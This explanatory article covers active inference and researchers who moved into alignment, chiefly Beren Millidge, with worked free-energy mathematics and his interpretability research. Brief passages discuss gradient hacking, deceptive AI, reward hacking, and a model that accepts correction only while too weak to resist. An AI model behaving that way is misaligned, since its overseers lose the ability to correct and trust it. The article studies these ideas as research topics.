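# Researchers who moved between active inference and AI alignment, and what they carried with them

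## What are active inference and alignment research, and what counts as moving between them?

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as one process. An agent makes its observations match its predictions, either by revising the predictions or by changing the world. Alignment research is the attempt to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals people intend for them. A few researchers have moved between the fields, either by leaving one for the other or by working in one with the tools of the other. They took mathematics and criticisms with them. Their moves may have brought the two communities into closer contact, or may only have taken people out of one of them.

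### From predictive processing to active inference

Predictive processing is the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, trace the idea to Hermann von Helmholtz, who saw that the image on the retina does not determine what is out there, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image. To tell them apart, the brain needs a generative model, which is a model of how causes in the world produce sensations, and prior beliefs, such as that objects keep their size when they move away. The model has several levels. In reading, the brain uses the meaning of a phrase to predict words, the words to predict letters, and the letters to predict edges. At each level it compares the prediction with the input and passes the difference, called the prediction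 error, to the level above.

Predictive coding is a specific algorithm for doing this. *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars* reserves the name for the message-passing, in which predictions travel down and only prediction errors travel up. Machine-learning researchers also use predictive coding to train artificial neural networks without standard backpropagation, which calculates how each connection should change. A researcher can work on the algorithm without holding any view about how living things act.

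The free energy principle is a far broader claim. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, holds that one can describe anything that persists as minimising a bound on its own surprise. "Surprise" here means the negative logarithm of an observation's probability, so less probable observations are more surprising. A core body temperature of 25°C is very surprising for a human in this sense, even if the person doesn't feel surprised.

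In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask, "if things exist, what must they do?" They compare the principle to the principle of least action in physics and concede that, as mathematics, it cannot be falsified. It yields a testable theory only when a researcher commits to a specific generative model. De Vries (2026), an electrical engineer, sets out the assumptions more clearly in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*. The system's states must follow noisy dynamics, their overall probability distribution must hold steady, and a set of boundary states (a "Markov blanket") must statistically separate inside from outside. Under these assumptions, the system tends to drift back towards its more probable states. Interpreting the internal states as beliefs about the outside world is a further step, and de Vries notes that the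 dynamics do not require it. A reader who misses this could mistake the principle for a discovery about brains, which its proponents do not claim it is.

Active inference is the theory of action built on the free energy principle. If a woman at her desk predicts that she will soon be holding a cup of tea but her hand is empty, there is a prediction error. She can remove the error by revising the prediction, which is perception, or by reaching out until her sensations match the prediction, which is action. Jan Kulveit, who leads an alignment research group, used this example in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan.

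In Adams and colleagues' account of the reach, the motor cortex sends down a prediction of the signals that the arm's sensors would give if the arm were already extended. Circuits in the spinal cord compare that prediction with the signals arriving from the muscles. The difference excites motor neurons, the muscles contract, and the error shrinks as the arm approaches the predicted position. Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, describe this as a feedback loop whose set point is the prediction, rather like a thermostat's. The prediction stays fixed while the arm moves to match it, unlike in vision, where errors correct the prediction.

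Oddly, this makes the preferred state and the predicted state the same thing, an idea that Parr and his co-authors place at the heart of the theory. The mathematics represents the woman's wish for tea as a confident expectation of tea. Kulveit told Filan that neuroscientists now largely accept the part about predicting sensory input but still disagree about the extension to action.

### Variational free energy

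An agent usually cannot calculate its surprise. To find the probability of an observation it would have to add up the probabilities of every hidden situation that could have produced it, and de Vries points out that even a small model with 80 parameters, each with ten possible values, needs a sum of 10^80 terms. The way round is to minimise a computable quantity that never falls below the surprise. That quantity is variational free energy:

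F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

The letter o stands for the observation, the sensory data that have arrived, and s for the hidden states of the world that might have caused it. The generative model, p(o,s), gives the probability of that state and that observation occurring together. The agent's current belief about the hidden states is q(s), a probability distribution it can adjust. The symbol ln is the natural logarithm, and E_q is the average over the hidden states, weighted by q(s). *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* uses "belief" to mean only a probabilistic representation of unknown variables, without implying conscious opinion.

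The bound follows from one substitution. By the product rule of probability, p(o,s) equals p(s|o) times p(o), where p(s|o) is the correct Bayesian answer to what the hidden state is, given the observation. Putting this into the formula gives:

F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The last term, −ln p(o), is the surprise. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's belief is from the correct answer and is never negative. F therefore cannot be smaller than the surprise, and equals it exactly when the belief is correct.

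Some invented numbers for the cup show what perception and action each contribute. The hidden state is whether the hand is holding the cup. In the agent's model, the probability that it is holding the cup is 0.9, because the agent expects to be drinking tea. The observation is whether the palm feels contact, which has a probability of 0.9 if the hand is holding the cup and 0.1 if it isn't. At the start, the palm feels no contact.

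| Stage | Sensation | Belief that the cup is in hand | F | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | No contact | 0.90 | 2.08 | 1.71 |
| After perception | No contact | 0.50 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| After reaching, with the belief updated | Contact | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Revising the belief can lower F only as far as the surprise, because the model gives "no contact" a probability of 0.18 whatever the belief. Reaching can change the surprise itself by producing a different observation. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) makes the general point, against a common statement in the literature, that minimising free energy minimises an upper bound on surprise but not necessarily the surprise itself.

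The toy example leaves out time. An agent choosing among plans can't yet observe their results, so active inference uses a separate score, expected free energy, which combines how well a plan is expected to satisfy the agent's preferences with how much information it is expected to provide.

Machine-learning researchers call the negative of variational free energy the "evidence lower bound", and they use it to train models that have nothing to do with brains. A researcher who moves from machine learning to active inference, or the other way, already knows this part of the mathematics.

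### Alignment research, and why a theory of agents might interest it

People who work on alignment do not agree on how to define it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a common definition, that an AI's goals, values and behaviours should be consistent with what its creators or operators intend. It adds that scientists largely do not know what coherent goals or values today's leading systems have, if any, so in practice most research concerns behaviour alone. The UK AI Security Institute, which funds research, defines the work more concretely in *Our priority research areas*, as finding ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and to design systems that do not attempt them.

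Alignment research takes place in AI companies, non-profits, universities and government institutes, and much of the argument about it happens on public forums such as LessWrong. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety, which also includes work on robustness and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained network), has about 600 full-time equivalents in 67 active organisations. The post describes its estimate as an intuitive guess, made after looking at team pages, LinkedIn and published output. One commenter noticed that every revision of the historical numbers had been upwards and suggested an undercount of 50 to 100 per cent. On the unrevised figure, six newcomers from active inference would make up one per cent of the field.

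Alignment funding is available to researchers from other fields. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries from a fund of about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The fund's page, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, offers support to disciplines "from computer sciences to cognitive science", so an active inference researcher could have applied without changing jobs.

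Active inference is attractive for alignment research because many alignment researchers worry about systems that model the world and act on it to bring about particular outcomes, and active inference describes such an agent mathematically, with beliefs, preferences and actions in one set of equations. Its emphasis on models has some support from outside the theory. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent which performs close enough to the best possible across a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof covers environments whose state the agent observes in full, whereas in active inference the agent has to infer hidden states. It applies equally to agents that learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error to obtain more reward, so it supports an interest in world models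 without favouring active inference over its competitors.

How much people in alignment want such a theory depends on whether they think alignment requires clearing up basic confusions about what agents are. GreaterWrong's *Agent Foundations* records that some do, while others prefer more prosaic approaches. Active inference naturally appeals more to the first group. Kulveit belongs to it, since he told Filan that something like a "physics of agency" would improve the chances of solving alignment. Active inference offers less to an engineer with a misbehaving language model. Friston and colleagues say that the principle behind it is probably not useful alone, just as the principle of least action does not tell anyone how to throw a ball. The engineer would also need a specific generative model of the system, which the principle does not supply.

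### Changing field, adopting ideas and working in both

A researcher changes field by taking a post whose main work is in the other field. For example, a neuroscientist who finishes a doctorate on active inference and then joins an alignment organisation to study language models has changed field. Joining an AI company does not by itself count, because many people at these companies do no alignment research.

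Adoption means using the other field's ideas or questions without taking a post in it. Kulveit, for example, wrote about language models as unusual active inference agents while leading an alignment group. It also covers active inference researchers who write about AI safety while holding posts in neuroscience or engineering.

People who hold posts in both fields at once, or publish in both for years, form a separate case. They aren't movers, because they haven't left either field, and the second field takes up too much of their working life for them to count as adopters. They are important to the question of contact because they can connect the two communities without either one losing people. A person can also pass through more than one of these categories. For example, someone may adopt alignment questions as a doctoral student, spend a year publishing in both fields, and then leave active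 inference altogether.

Training in general computational neuroscience does not count as training in active inference. Computational neuroscience is the mathematical modelling of nervous systems, and active inference is one school within it. The schools can differ greatly, for example on motor control. In optimal control theory, as Parr and colleagues describe it, the brain uses an inverse model to work out the commands needed to achieve a goal and a forward model to predict the results. In active inference, the brain uses only the forward model, and reflexes do the rest. Parr and his co-authors regard these theories as largely compatible, but a student could write a thesis on optimal control and take a job in alignment without ever having used variational free energy.

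The same caution applies to people who advise alignment projects. The UK government lists Marcelo Mattar, an assistant professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, on the advisory board for its fund. His role shows a link between neuroscience and alignment, but one would want a thesis, publication or post on active inference to establish a link to that field.

### The evidence and its limits

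Nobody appears to have counted how many researchers have moved between these two fields. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts people by organisation but does not record what they trained in, so it cannot provide that number. The available evidence consists of CVs, memoirs, author lists and forum comments about a few individuals.

These documents have different limitations. A CV gives posts and dates but no reasons, and its owner chooses what to include. A memoir gives reasons, but often years after the event. Author lists prove collaboration but leave out smaller contributions. For instance, Friston and colleagues credit Beren Millidge, an active inference researcher who later went into alignment, with suggesting that Noether's theorem would be a better analogy for the free energy principle than least action. The credit is in a footnote, so a search by author would not find it. A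 forum comment shows that someone engaged with an idea on a particular day, but not that the idea changed their work.

With so few cases, a statement such as "most of them left academia" might rest on three people out of four, and it means very little without that count. People who write in public are also over-represented, because an alignment researcher with a blog has published opinions about active inference, while someone who leaves an active inference group for a company that publishes little may leave no record but a new job title. These quiet departures are the most likely to be a loss to the field they left, so the public record probably makes the moves look more like an exchange of ideas than they were.

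Motives are even harder to establish, because a list of someone's jobs doesn't show why they moved. A researcher who takes a better-paid job may have lost faith in the theory or may have needed the money. A motive counts as known only if the person has stated it, and even then only as that person's account.

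## How did Beren Millidge get from active inference to alignment, and then to industry?

Beren Millidge has documented his work more fully than anyone else who moved between active inference and alignment, through a CV, a long memoir of his doctorate and years of blog posts. He trained in neuroscience and machine learning, held alignment jobs for about ten months in 2022 and 2023, and has since worked at a company that builds AI models.

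### From linguistics to the free energy principle

Millidge studied psychology, philosophy and linguistics at Oxford from 2013 to 2016. He went there for theoretical syntax, found he preferred neuroscience, and began to worry that his degree would never get him a job, so he applied for a master's in AI at Edinburgh. In his memoir, written mostly in 2021, he recalls that he arrived with almost no programming experience and took a mathematical machine-learning course despite scoring zero on its preparatory questions. By then he had also read some LessWrong and thought AI sounded "cool and important but potentially dangerous".

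Millidge came to predictive coding more or less by accident. The supervisors of four machine-learning projects turned him down for his master's dissertation, so he got his fifth choice, Richard Shillcock's project on modelling autistic savantism with neural networks. While avoiding that project, he came across predictive coding and the free energy principle, and he turned the dissertation into a predictive processing account of autism. It won a prize, and Shillcock offered him a PhD place. Millidge accepted after two weeks of applying for jobs without getting an interview.

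Millidge started his PhD in 2017, and it went badly for two years. He spent much of the first six months on an idea for a startup, then tried analysing eye movements but didn't enjoy the statistics. In November 2018, with nothing publishable, he decided to work only on predictive coding and the free energy principle, because nothing else had held his interest for more than a year. He took about two weeks to understand two of Friston's papers. His first publishable paper, which combined active inference with deep reinforcement learning, followed in June 2019.

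That paper led to an invitation from the University of Sussex, where Christopher Buckley and Anil Seth worked on active inference and predictive coding. Millidge spent 2020 there and says that year saved his doctorate. He had mentors for the first time and worked closely with Alexander Tschantz, another PhD student, who knew the reinforcement learning literature and the practical tricks that make its methods work. Friston examined the thesis in June 2021 and passed it without corrections. Millidge learned active inference and mainstream machine learning together at Sussex, so it takes some care to tell which he used later.

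### Doubts, and a move without a stated reason

Millidge already doubted his subject when he finished. In the memoir's introduction, he hopes that he has not spent three and a half years on "some incredibly strange side-alley", but adds that he probably has. In his reflections from mid-2021, he wrote that predictive coding and active inference had produced some theoretical insights. He was disappointed that they had not turned out to be vital for machine learning or artificial general intelligence, as he had once hoped they would, but he did not call the theory false or mention safety.

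He had nonetheless just taken a job based on that hope. In autumn 2020 he turned down an offer from Entrepreneur First, a programme for people founding startups, for a postdoctoral post at Oxford with Rafal Bogacz. The programme's investment terms were poor, and he still thought predictive coding might explain how the brain works out which of its connections to change. The MRC Brain Network Dynamics Unit's *A warm welcome to Beren* describes his goal as merging machine learning and neuroscience to understand intelligence in brains and, eventually, in machines, but does not mention alignment.

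According to his CV, Millidge started the Oxford post in April 2021. From February 2022 he also worked for VERSES, which develops active inference commercially, advising on vision, robotics and logistics. His name appears on the company's white paper. He left both jobs in September 2022 to become head of research at Conjecture, a London company working on alignment.

Millidge does not explain in the CV or the memoir why he chose Conjecture. He comes closest in a section he added to the memoir in 2023, after he had moved. He writes there that he had probably stayed too long in academia, that a few technology companies had made most of the breakthroughs in machine learning, and that predictive coding now seemed unlikely to bring the breakthrough in neuroscience he had kept expecting. "You cannot stay in academia forever if you want to make an impact," he concludes. These are reasons for leaving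 neuroscience, but they would equally have been reasons to join OpenAI. He regrets never having tried for an internship at a leading AI laboratory, and imagines what joining OpenAI in 2018 would have been like.

Millidge had followed LessWrong on and off since 2013, about four years before he discovered the free energy principle, so active inference cannot have introduced him to alignment. He says he was too intimidated to contribute until writing posts there became his official job. He also says he can bring what he learned in academia to "AI safety and other pressing problems", but he wrote this with hindsight and does not give it as his reason for moving. We therefore can't conclude that an old worry about AI won out as his hopes for predictive coding faded.

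### Ten months in alignment posts

At Conjecture, Millidge managed four full-time researchers and two interns, who worked mainly on the interpretability of large language models. He left in May 2023 to help found Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London. By his account, he was one of four co-founders and helped raise the first funding, set up the organisation, choose its direction and hire its initial team. He left Apollo in July 2023 to start Zyphra.

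Millidge spent about eight months at Conjecture and two at Apollo, though his CV lists only months, so each figure could be off by a few weeks. Before that, he had worked mainly on predictive coding and active inference for nearly four years. Two months is very little time to shape an organisation, but these were Apollo's first months, when decisions about staff and direction probably mattered most. His CV does not show how much of Apollo's later work originated with him.

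In this period he published mostly on forums. Only three of the 63 publications on his CV are interpretability work from 2022. One is a paper, written with colleagues at Conjecture, on how a network divides the space of its possible activations. The other two are forum posts, one on singular value decompositions and one on sparse autoencoders.

### What the post with Sid Black found

Sid Black, Millidge's colleague at Conjecture, co-wrote the post on singular value decompositions but said in the comments that the work was mostly Millidge's. The post was Millidge's most upvoted on the forum in April 2024.

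The post deals with a basic difficulty in interpretability, which is that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A language model stores what it has learned in matrices, which are large tables of numbers called weights. Millidge and Black suspected that directions, meaning particular mixtures of many neurons' activity, would be better units of analysis than neurons.

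Singular value decomposition is a standard way to find the directions on which a matrix acts most strongly. It splits the matrix M into separate channels, so that for an input x:

xM = Σᵢ σᵢ (x·uᵢ) vᵢ

Channel i measures how much of the input lies along the direction uᵢ, multiplies that amount by a strength σᵢ (the singular value), and outputs the result along the direction vᵢ. The sum of all the channels' outputs is the matrix's output.

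Millidge and Black applied this to OpenAI's GPT-2 models. These are transformers, in which each layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. At the end, the model converts that list into a score for each of about 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A channel's output direction is a list of the same length, so the researchers could put it through the same conversion and see which tokens scored highest, without running any text through the model. If those tokens were related, the channel had a recognisable subject.

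In one attention head (a component that moves information between words) near the end of the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, the channels concerned reading, writing and social media. Across the later layers, Millidge and Black judged 70 to 80 per cent of the 50 strongest channels to be highly interpretable. They also used GPT-3 to label channels automatically. When they deleted a single channel from the weights, the scores of tokens on its subject changed much more than those of other tokens. Millidge admitted in the discussion that changing the model's actual output was harder, because several layers seemed to do similar work.

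One reader observed that the same decomposition also gives readable clusters when applied to a table of word counts for each document, so readable clusters do not show that a network is processing meaning in any sophisticated way. The deletions partly answer this objection, since they show that the model uses the channels, but they do not show what it uses them for. Another reader pointed out that the method cannot find more directions than the matrix has dimensions, whereas a network probably stores many more features than that by letting them overlap. Millidge agreed and replied that he was also looking at sparse coding, which does not have this limit. That work presumably led to the post on sparse autoencoders that he wrote with Lee Sharkey and a third colleague.

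Later tests supported the finding mainly for late layers. *Traveling Words* (2023) applied the same probe and found interpretable patterns in none of the attention heads in layer 0, only one in layer 5, and most in layer 11. Davis Brown, who had done similar work on image-recognition networks, reported that the strongest channel was systematically less interpretable than the others. In one network it responded to something like fur or hair, which many kinds of picture contain. *Small Singular Values Matter* compared transformer weights with what random matrices would look like and found signs of learning among the smallest singular values as well as the largest, so a researcher who looks only at the strongest channels will miss some of what the model has learned.

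Interpretability researchers still cite the post. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, a tutorial, uses its result as a reason to learn SVD, and both *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) and *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (2026) list it as a reference. Similar methods have also appeared at the main machine-learning conferences. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split attention heads and other parts of transformers into singular directions, and found several independent computations within a single head. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) does something similar for CLIP, a model that connects images with text. These last two papers may not have been influenced by the post, because SVD is an obvious method to try and researchers had already used it on networks' activations.

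Sparse autoencoders have so far done better than singular value decomposition (SVD). *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) describes them as one of the extra models that interpretability work commonly relies on. It proposes SVD as an alternative that takes less compute, needs no training and works on the original weights. Millidge worked on both methods in 2022.

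### How much came from active inference

Very little of the interpretability work drew on active inference. It required linear algebra, which Millidge had learned in his master's year, and a knowledge of transformers, which he had started reading about in autumn 2020 while playing with GPT-3. No step in the post's decomposition involves variational free energy or a generative model of the world.

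It does contain one trace of his neuroscience. Millidge and Black based their guess about directions partly on research into associative memory, which studies how a network can recover a whole pattern from a fragment. Millidge's publications from his Oxford years include a general framework for such networks. However, this is a link to computational neuroscience in general, not to active inference specifically.

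The same goes for his post on gradient hacking, the possibility that a model might interfere with its own training to protect its goals. The title calls this "extremely difficult". In a forum comment on the related worry about deceptive AI, Millidge draws on machine learning to argue that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, is a more powerful optimiser than evolution, and that this makes deceptive agents hard to produce. He adds that developers have much more control over an AI's thinking than evolution had over ours.

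His posts on human values, empathy and sexuality belong to a different group, in which he treats people as a working example of how a mind acquires values. He sets out this approach most fully in a forum exchange about whether AI could acquire human-like social instincts. Writing as beren, he argues that people learn much of their morality from culture, through predictive models of the world, and that instincts account for less of it than the other writer supposes. His example is the universal compassion of utilitarians. He says hardly anyone felt it before the eighteenth century, but some people now feel it viscerally because they have encountered the idea often enough. He wants to know how innate reward signals in the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates basic drives, combine with learned concepts to make someone care about beings they will never meet. If researchers understood that,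 they might be able to give an AI values that it acts on as well as describes.

Apart from its predictive models of the world, which might suggest active inference, this account comes from reinforcement learning. In Millidge's picture, the brain has reward signals and a learned value function, which estimates how good a situation is. Active inference has no separate reward, because it builds preferences into its predictions. At Oxford, Millidge also worked on how the brain might learn about several types of reward at once. His posts on values therefore draw a good deal on neuroscience, but mostly on a part of it that active inference tries to replace.

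None of the 18 post titles on the April 2024 list mentions active inference, predictive coding or the free energy principle. But Millidge's distinction between direct and amortised optimisation grew out of his work at Sussex, and is the clearest link to that earlier research.

### At Zyphra, still writing about alignment

Millidge has been at Zyphra since July 2023, nearly four times as long as he spent in alignment posts. On his website he now calls it "an open superintelligence company" and says that he leads its technical teams. The papers from his first years there describe language models, a training dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens and a faster way to process long texts across many chips. This work makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. He has therefore changed fields twice, and he left his last alignment job less than a year after his last neuroscience job.

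Millidge left active inference gradually. His CV still lists his visiting fellowship at Sussex as current, and at least eight of his publications from 2023 and 2024 concern predictive coding, active inference or the free energy principle. But the publication dates exaggerate how active he was in those years. One of these papers, on the collective behaviour of animals, came out in 2024, but he began helping with its mathematics in April 2020.

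He also continues to write about alignment. In *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem*, Millidge (2025) discusses recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve themselves or build their own successors. Many alignment theorists have assumed that such a system must have exactly the right values before the process begins. Millidge compares this to launching a rocket at Mars and never correcting its course. The rocket will miss, however carefully the launch angle is calculated. Real spacecraft reach Mars because they measure and correct their errors on the way.

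He proposes to treat an AI's values similarly. Evaluations and interpretability methods would measure them, and further training or direct edits to the model would correct them. Since a correction that comes too late can make things worse, developers would pause after each round of improvement to check the system. The plan requires a starting model already reasonably well aligned, and Millidge thinks some current models, such as Claude, may be good enough.

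One commenter rejected that premise, arguing that the main danger is that the first system may have the wrong goals from the start, not that good values may drift. Such a system might accept correction only while it was too weak to resist, so feedback would fail just when people needed it, however good the steering was. The disagreement is therefore more about today's models than about control theory, and the rocket analogy can't settle it because a rocket has no goals that would lead it to resist correction.

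This is perhaps as close as Millidge's later alignment writing comes to active inference, which also treats movement as feedback control. But he recommends control theory as engineers use it and does not mention active inference. He had studied control theory during his PhD, and had used it to help navigate a student-built hyperloop pod.

Eighteen months later, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*, Millidge (2026) suggested ways to stop models from earning reward by means their designers never intended. He conceded that industry had not adopted the distribution-matching methods he had explored earlier.

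## What did Millidge's research conclude about active inference and reinforcement learning?

Millidge's distribution-matching methods grew out of his doctoral research on how active inference differs from reinforcement learning. At first he hoped that active inference would do better, particularly at exploring. He came to think that the two are nearly the same, and that the part of active inference responsible for exploration does not follow from the free energy principle. The papers behind these conclusions date from 2020 and 2021. Looking back in 2024, he called his results mostly negative.

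### Scaling up active inference

When Millidge began, active inference programs could handle only toy problems, such as finding a route across a small grid. They kept their model of the world in tables, which listed the probability of each observation in each state and of each state following another. A grid of 25 squares needs only 625 transition probabilities for each action. But there are about 10^30 possible black-and-white images of just ten by ten pixels, so no table could cover camera images.

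Millidge replaced the tables with neural networks and borrowed training techniques from deep reinforcement learning. The new programs did about as well as deep reinforcement learning on small tasks. He later decided he had been wrong to ask whether active inference could scale, because its most general form turns rewards into probabilities and uses approximate Bayesian inference to choose actions, which doesn't require tables. Earlier researchers had chosen models that stayed small.

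Searching through plans is a separate computational burden because, as Champion, Bowman and colleagues point out in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With four possible actions at each of ten steps, there are over a million plans. Reinforcement learning usually avoids this search by learning a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state. Millidge, Seth and colleagues showed in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) that active inference can do the same, so this isn't a basic difference between the approaches either.

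### Reward as a likelihood or as a prior

Bayesian inference has no goals of its own. Given a model and some data, it calculates what is probable, and an agent that wants something needs a way to write that into the model. Control as inference, the formulation of reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference, does this with an extra yes-or-no variable, O, which records whether a moment went optimally. The probability of "yes" depends on the reward r for taking action a in state s:

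p(O = yes | s, a) = e^r(s,a)

If rewards are zero or negative, a reward of 0 gives a probability of 1, and a reward of −2 gives about 0.14. The agent assumes that every future moment will go optimally and infers which actions would lead to that. Its model of the world stays separate from its goals.

Active inference changes the model itself so that the agent predicts the observations it prefers, without adding a variable. In Bayesian terms, active inference puts the reward into a prior over observations, whereas control as inference puts it into a likelihood (the probability of "optimal" given a state and action).

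This small difference changes how the agent explores. Control as inference includes a term that favours random actions, so its agent explores at random. Active inference includes a term for expected information gain, so its agent seeks out information. At an unfamiliar junction, the first agent would sometimes take a random turning, while the second would go and read the signpost.

To check that the difference came from where the reward is placed, Millidge and colleagues built a variant of active inference with the preferences in the likelihood. The information-gain term disappeared, leaving exactly the objective that control as inference uses when an agent can observe the state of the world directly. This is good evidence that the difference results from a modelling decision, which a programmer could make either way.

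Mixing an agent's goals into its world model biases the model towards the outcomes the agent wants. The agent still needs accurate predictions to achieve those outcomes, and it is not obvious how a biased model can provide them. Control as inference has a similar problem. Unless the designer specifies that the agent can influence the world only through its actions, the agent may in effect assume good luck and take excessive risks.

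Other researchers have also found the two approaches to be close. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) starts from optimal control with partial observations and derives a formulation equivalent to active inference. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* finds that one published version of active inference is a special case of control as inference. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), an engineering paper that uses active inference, introduces it simply as "a form of control-as-inference".

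Active inference uses preferred observations instead of a separate reward, but someone still has to specify them. One can turn rewards into preferences by making each observation's preferred probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, and turn preferences back into rewards by taking logarithms. In 2024, Millidge thought that researchers could easily move algorithms between active inference and reinforcement learning, and that active inference therefore had no special ingredient that would improve results on practical tasks. The only advantage claimed for it was better exploration.

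### What expected free energy measures

That claim depends on expected free energy, the score that active inference gives to a plan. Write π for the plan, s for the hidden states it may lead to and o for the observations it may produce. Let c(o) be the preferred distribution, which gives high probability to the observations the agent wants. The expected free energy is:

G(π) = E_q[ln q(s|π) − ln c(o,s)]

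E_q is an average over the states and observations the agent predicts if it follows the plan. The term q(s|π) is its belief about where the plan will lead, before any observation arrives. The biased model c(o,s) combines the preferences with the agent's ordinary way of interpreting observations, so c(o,s) = c(o) × q(s|o), where q(s|o) is the belief it would hold after observing o. Substituting this gives two terms:

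G(π) = −E_q[ln c(o)] − E_q KL[q(s|o) || q(s|π)]

The first term is low when the plan probably leads to preferred observations. The second subtracts the expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs. A plan from which the agent expects to learn more therefore gets a lower, better score.

Suppose one of two covered cups contains tea, and the agent has no idea which. It can lift a lid or sit still. Assume the preference term is 1.20 for both plans, because neither is pleasant in itself. Lifting a lid shows the agent which of the two equally likely cups has the tea, an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69. Subtracting this from 1.20 gives an expected free energy of 0.51 for lifting a lid, compared with 1.20 for sitting still, so the agent lifts a lid.

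Reinforcement learning researchers often get the same behaviour by adding a bonus for information to the reward. Proponents of active inference have regarded such bonuses as ad hoc and claimed that theirs comes from first principles. They argue that a living thing must minimise free energy, so it can only consistently believe that its future plans will do so too. Because the observations have not yet arrived, they say, it must minimise the free energy it expects.

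### Where the information term comes from

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) accept this reasoning but object that it doesn't show that G is the free energy an agent should expect. To test this, they extend variational free energy into the future with as few changes as possible.

Variational free energy compares the agent's belief after an observation with its model. To apply it to a plan, they kept that belief, q(s|o), and averaged over the observations the plan might produce. They call the result the free energy of the future:

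F_future(π) = E_q[ln q(s|o) − ln c(o,s)]

The formula differs from G only in its first term. Expected free energy has the belief before the observation, q(s|π), where the free energy of the future has the belief after it. Subtracting one formula from the other gives:

G(π) = F_future(π) − expected information gain

Subtracting an information-gain term from the natural extension of free energy gives expected free energy. Derived this way, the formula contains information gain because someone chose to include it, just as in reinforcement learning.

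Their second argument is that expected free energy (G), unlike variational free energy, is not an upper bound on surprise. A low variational free energy guarantees low surprise. For a plan, the counterpart of surprise is −E_q[ln c(o)], the expected surprise when the agent measures future observations against its preferences. The free energy of the future is never below this, but G normally is, because it equals expected surprise minus a quantity that can't be negative. A low G therefore doesn't guarantee low expected surprise. In the cups example, lifting the lid reduces G from 1.20 to 0.51 while expected surprise stays at 1.20.

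Errors in how the agent interprets observations add to G, however, and if they outweigh the information gain, G is an upper bound. Millidge and his co-authors expected this to be rare, since the agent is trying to reduce those errors and increase information gain.

They also say that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would avoid information, but this depends on how one writes the biased model. If the preferences are in the likelihood, the free energy includes a penalty for changing beliefs. With the model used for G above, the q(s|o) terms cancel and only −E_q[ln c(o)] remains, so the agent is indifferent between lifting the lid and sitting still. The agent has no reason to look in either case, which is enough for the main argument.

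Despite this argument, Bayesian agents can still have a reason to seek information. Suppose the agent can reach for only one cup but may look first. If it guesses, it gets tea half the time, and if it looks, it always does. An agent that plans both steps together, and knows it can choose a cup based on what it sees, will look first just because it wants tea. The formulas above leave this out because they treat each moment separately. Millidge and his co-authors say that a proper account would probably have to link several time steps and include learning. They also allow that the original continuous-time version of the free energy principle might provide a justification that their discrete version lacks.

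The 2020 paper is fairly mild. It says that nothing in it argues directly against using expected free energy, and it recommends experimenting with other objectives. Millidge was blunter in his 2024 retrospective, where he described the existing derivations as either wrong or assuming their conclusion. The mathematics was the same, and he said the retrospective contained no new conclusions.

### Evidence and divergence objectives

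The 2020 paper also proposed replacing G with the free energy of the expected future, which measures how far the agent's predicted future is from its preferred one. This quantity contains the same information-gain term as G. Once an observation arrives, it reduces to ordinary variational free energy, so the agent could use one objective for perception and planning.

In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) developed this into a general distinction between two kinds of objective. An evidence objective makes preferred outcomes as likely as possible by maximising the expected value of ln c(o), where c(o) is the preferred distribution of outcomes. This is ordinary utility maximisation. A divergence objective makes the whole distribution of outcomes match the preferred one by minimising KL[p(o|π)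 || c(o)], where p(o|π) is the distribution the agent expects from plan π.

Suppose an agent can produce either of two outcomes at will, A with a preferred probability of 0.7 and B with 0.3. In the table, entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are.

| Plan | Expected log preference | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | −0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |
| A 70%, B 30% | −0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
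| A 50%, B 50% | −0.780 | 0.693 | 0.087 |
| Always B | −1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |

An agent with an evidence objective always picks A, because replacing any B with an A raises the average. An agent with a divergence objective picks the 70/30 mix, which matches its preferences exactly. The columns are related by a simple identity:

divergence = −(expected log preference) − entropy

Minimising divergence therefore means getting preferred outcomes while keeping the range of outcomes broad. When the preferred distribution has a single sharp peak, there is almost no range to preserve, so the evidence and divergence objectives coincide. In a simulation where the preferred distribution had two peaks, Millidge and colleagues found that the evidence objective put all the outcomes in a narrow spike at the higher peak, while the divergence objective reproduced both peaks almost perfectly.

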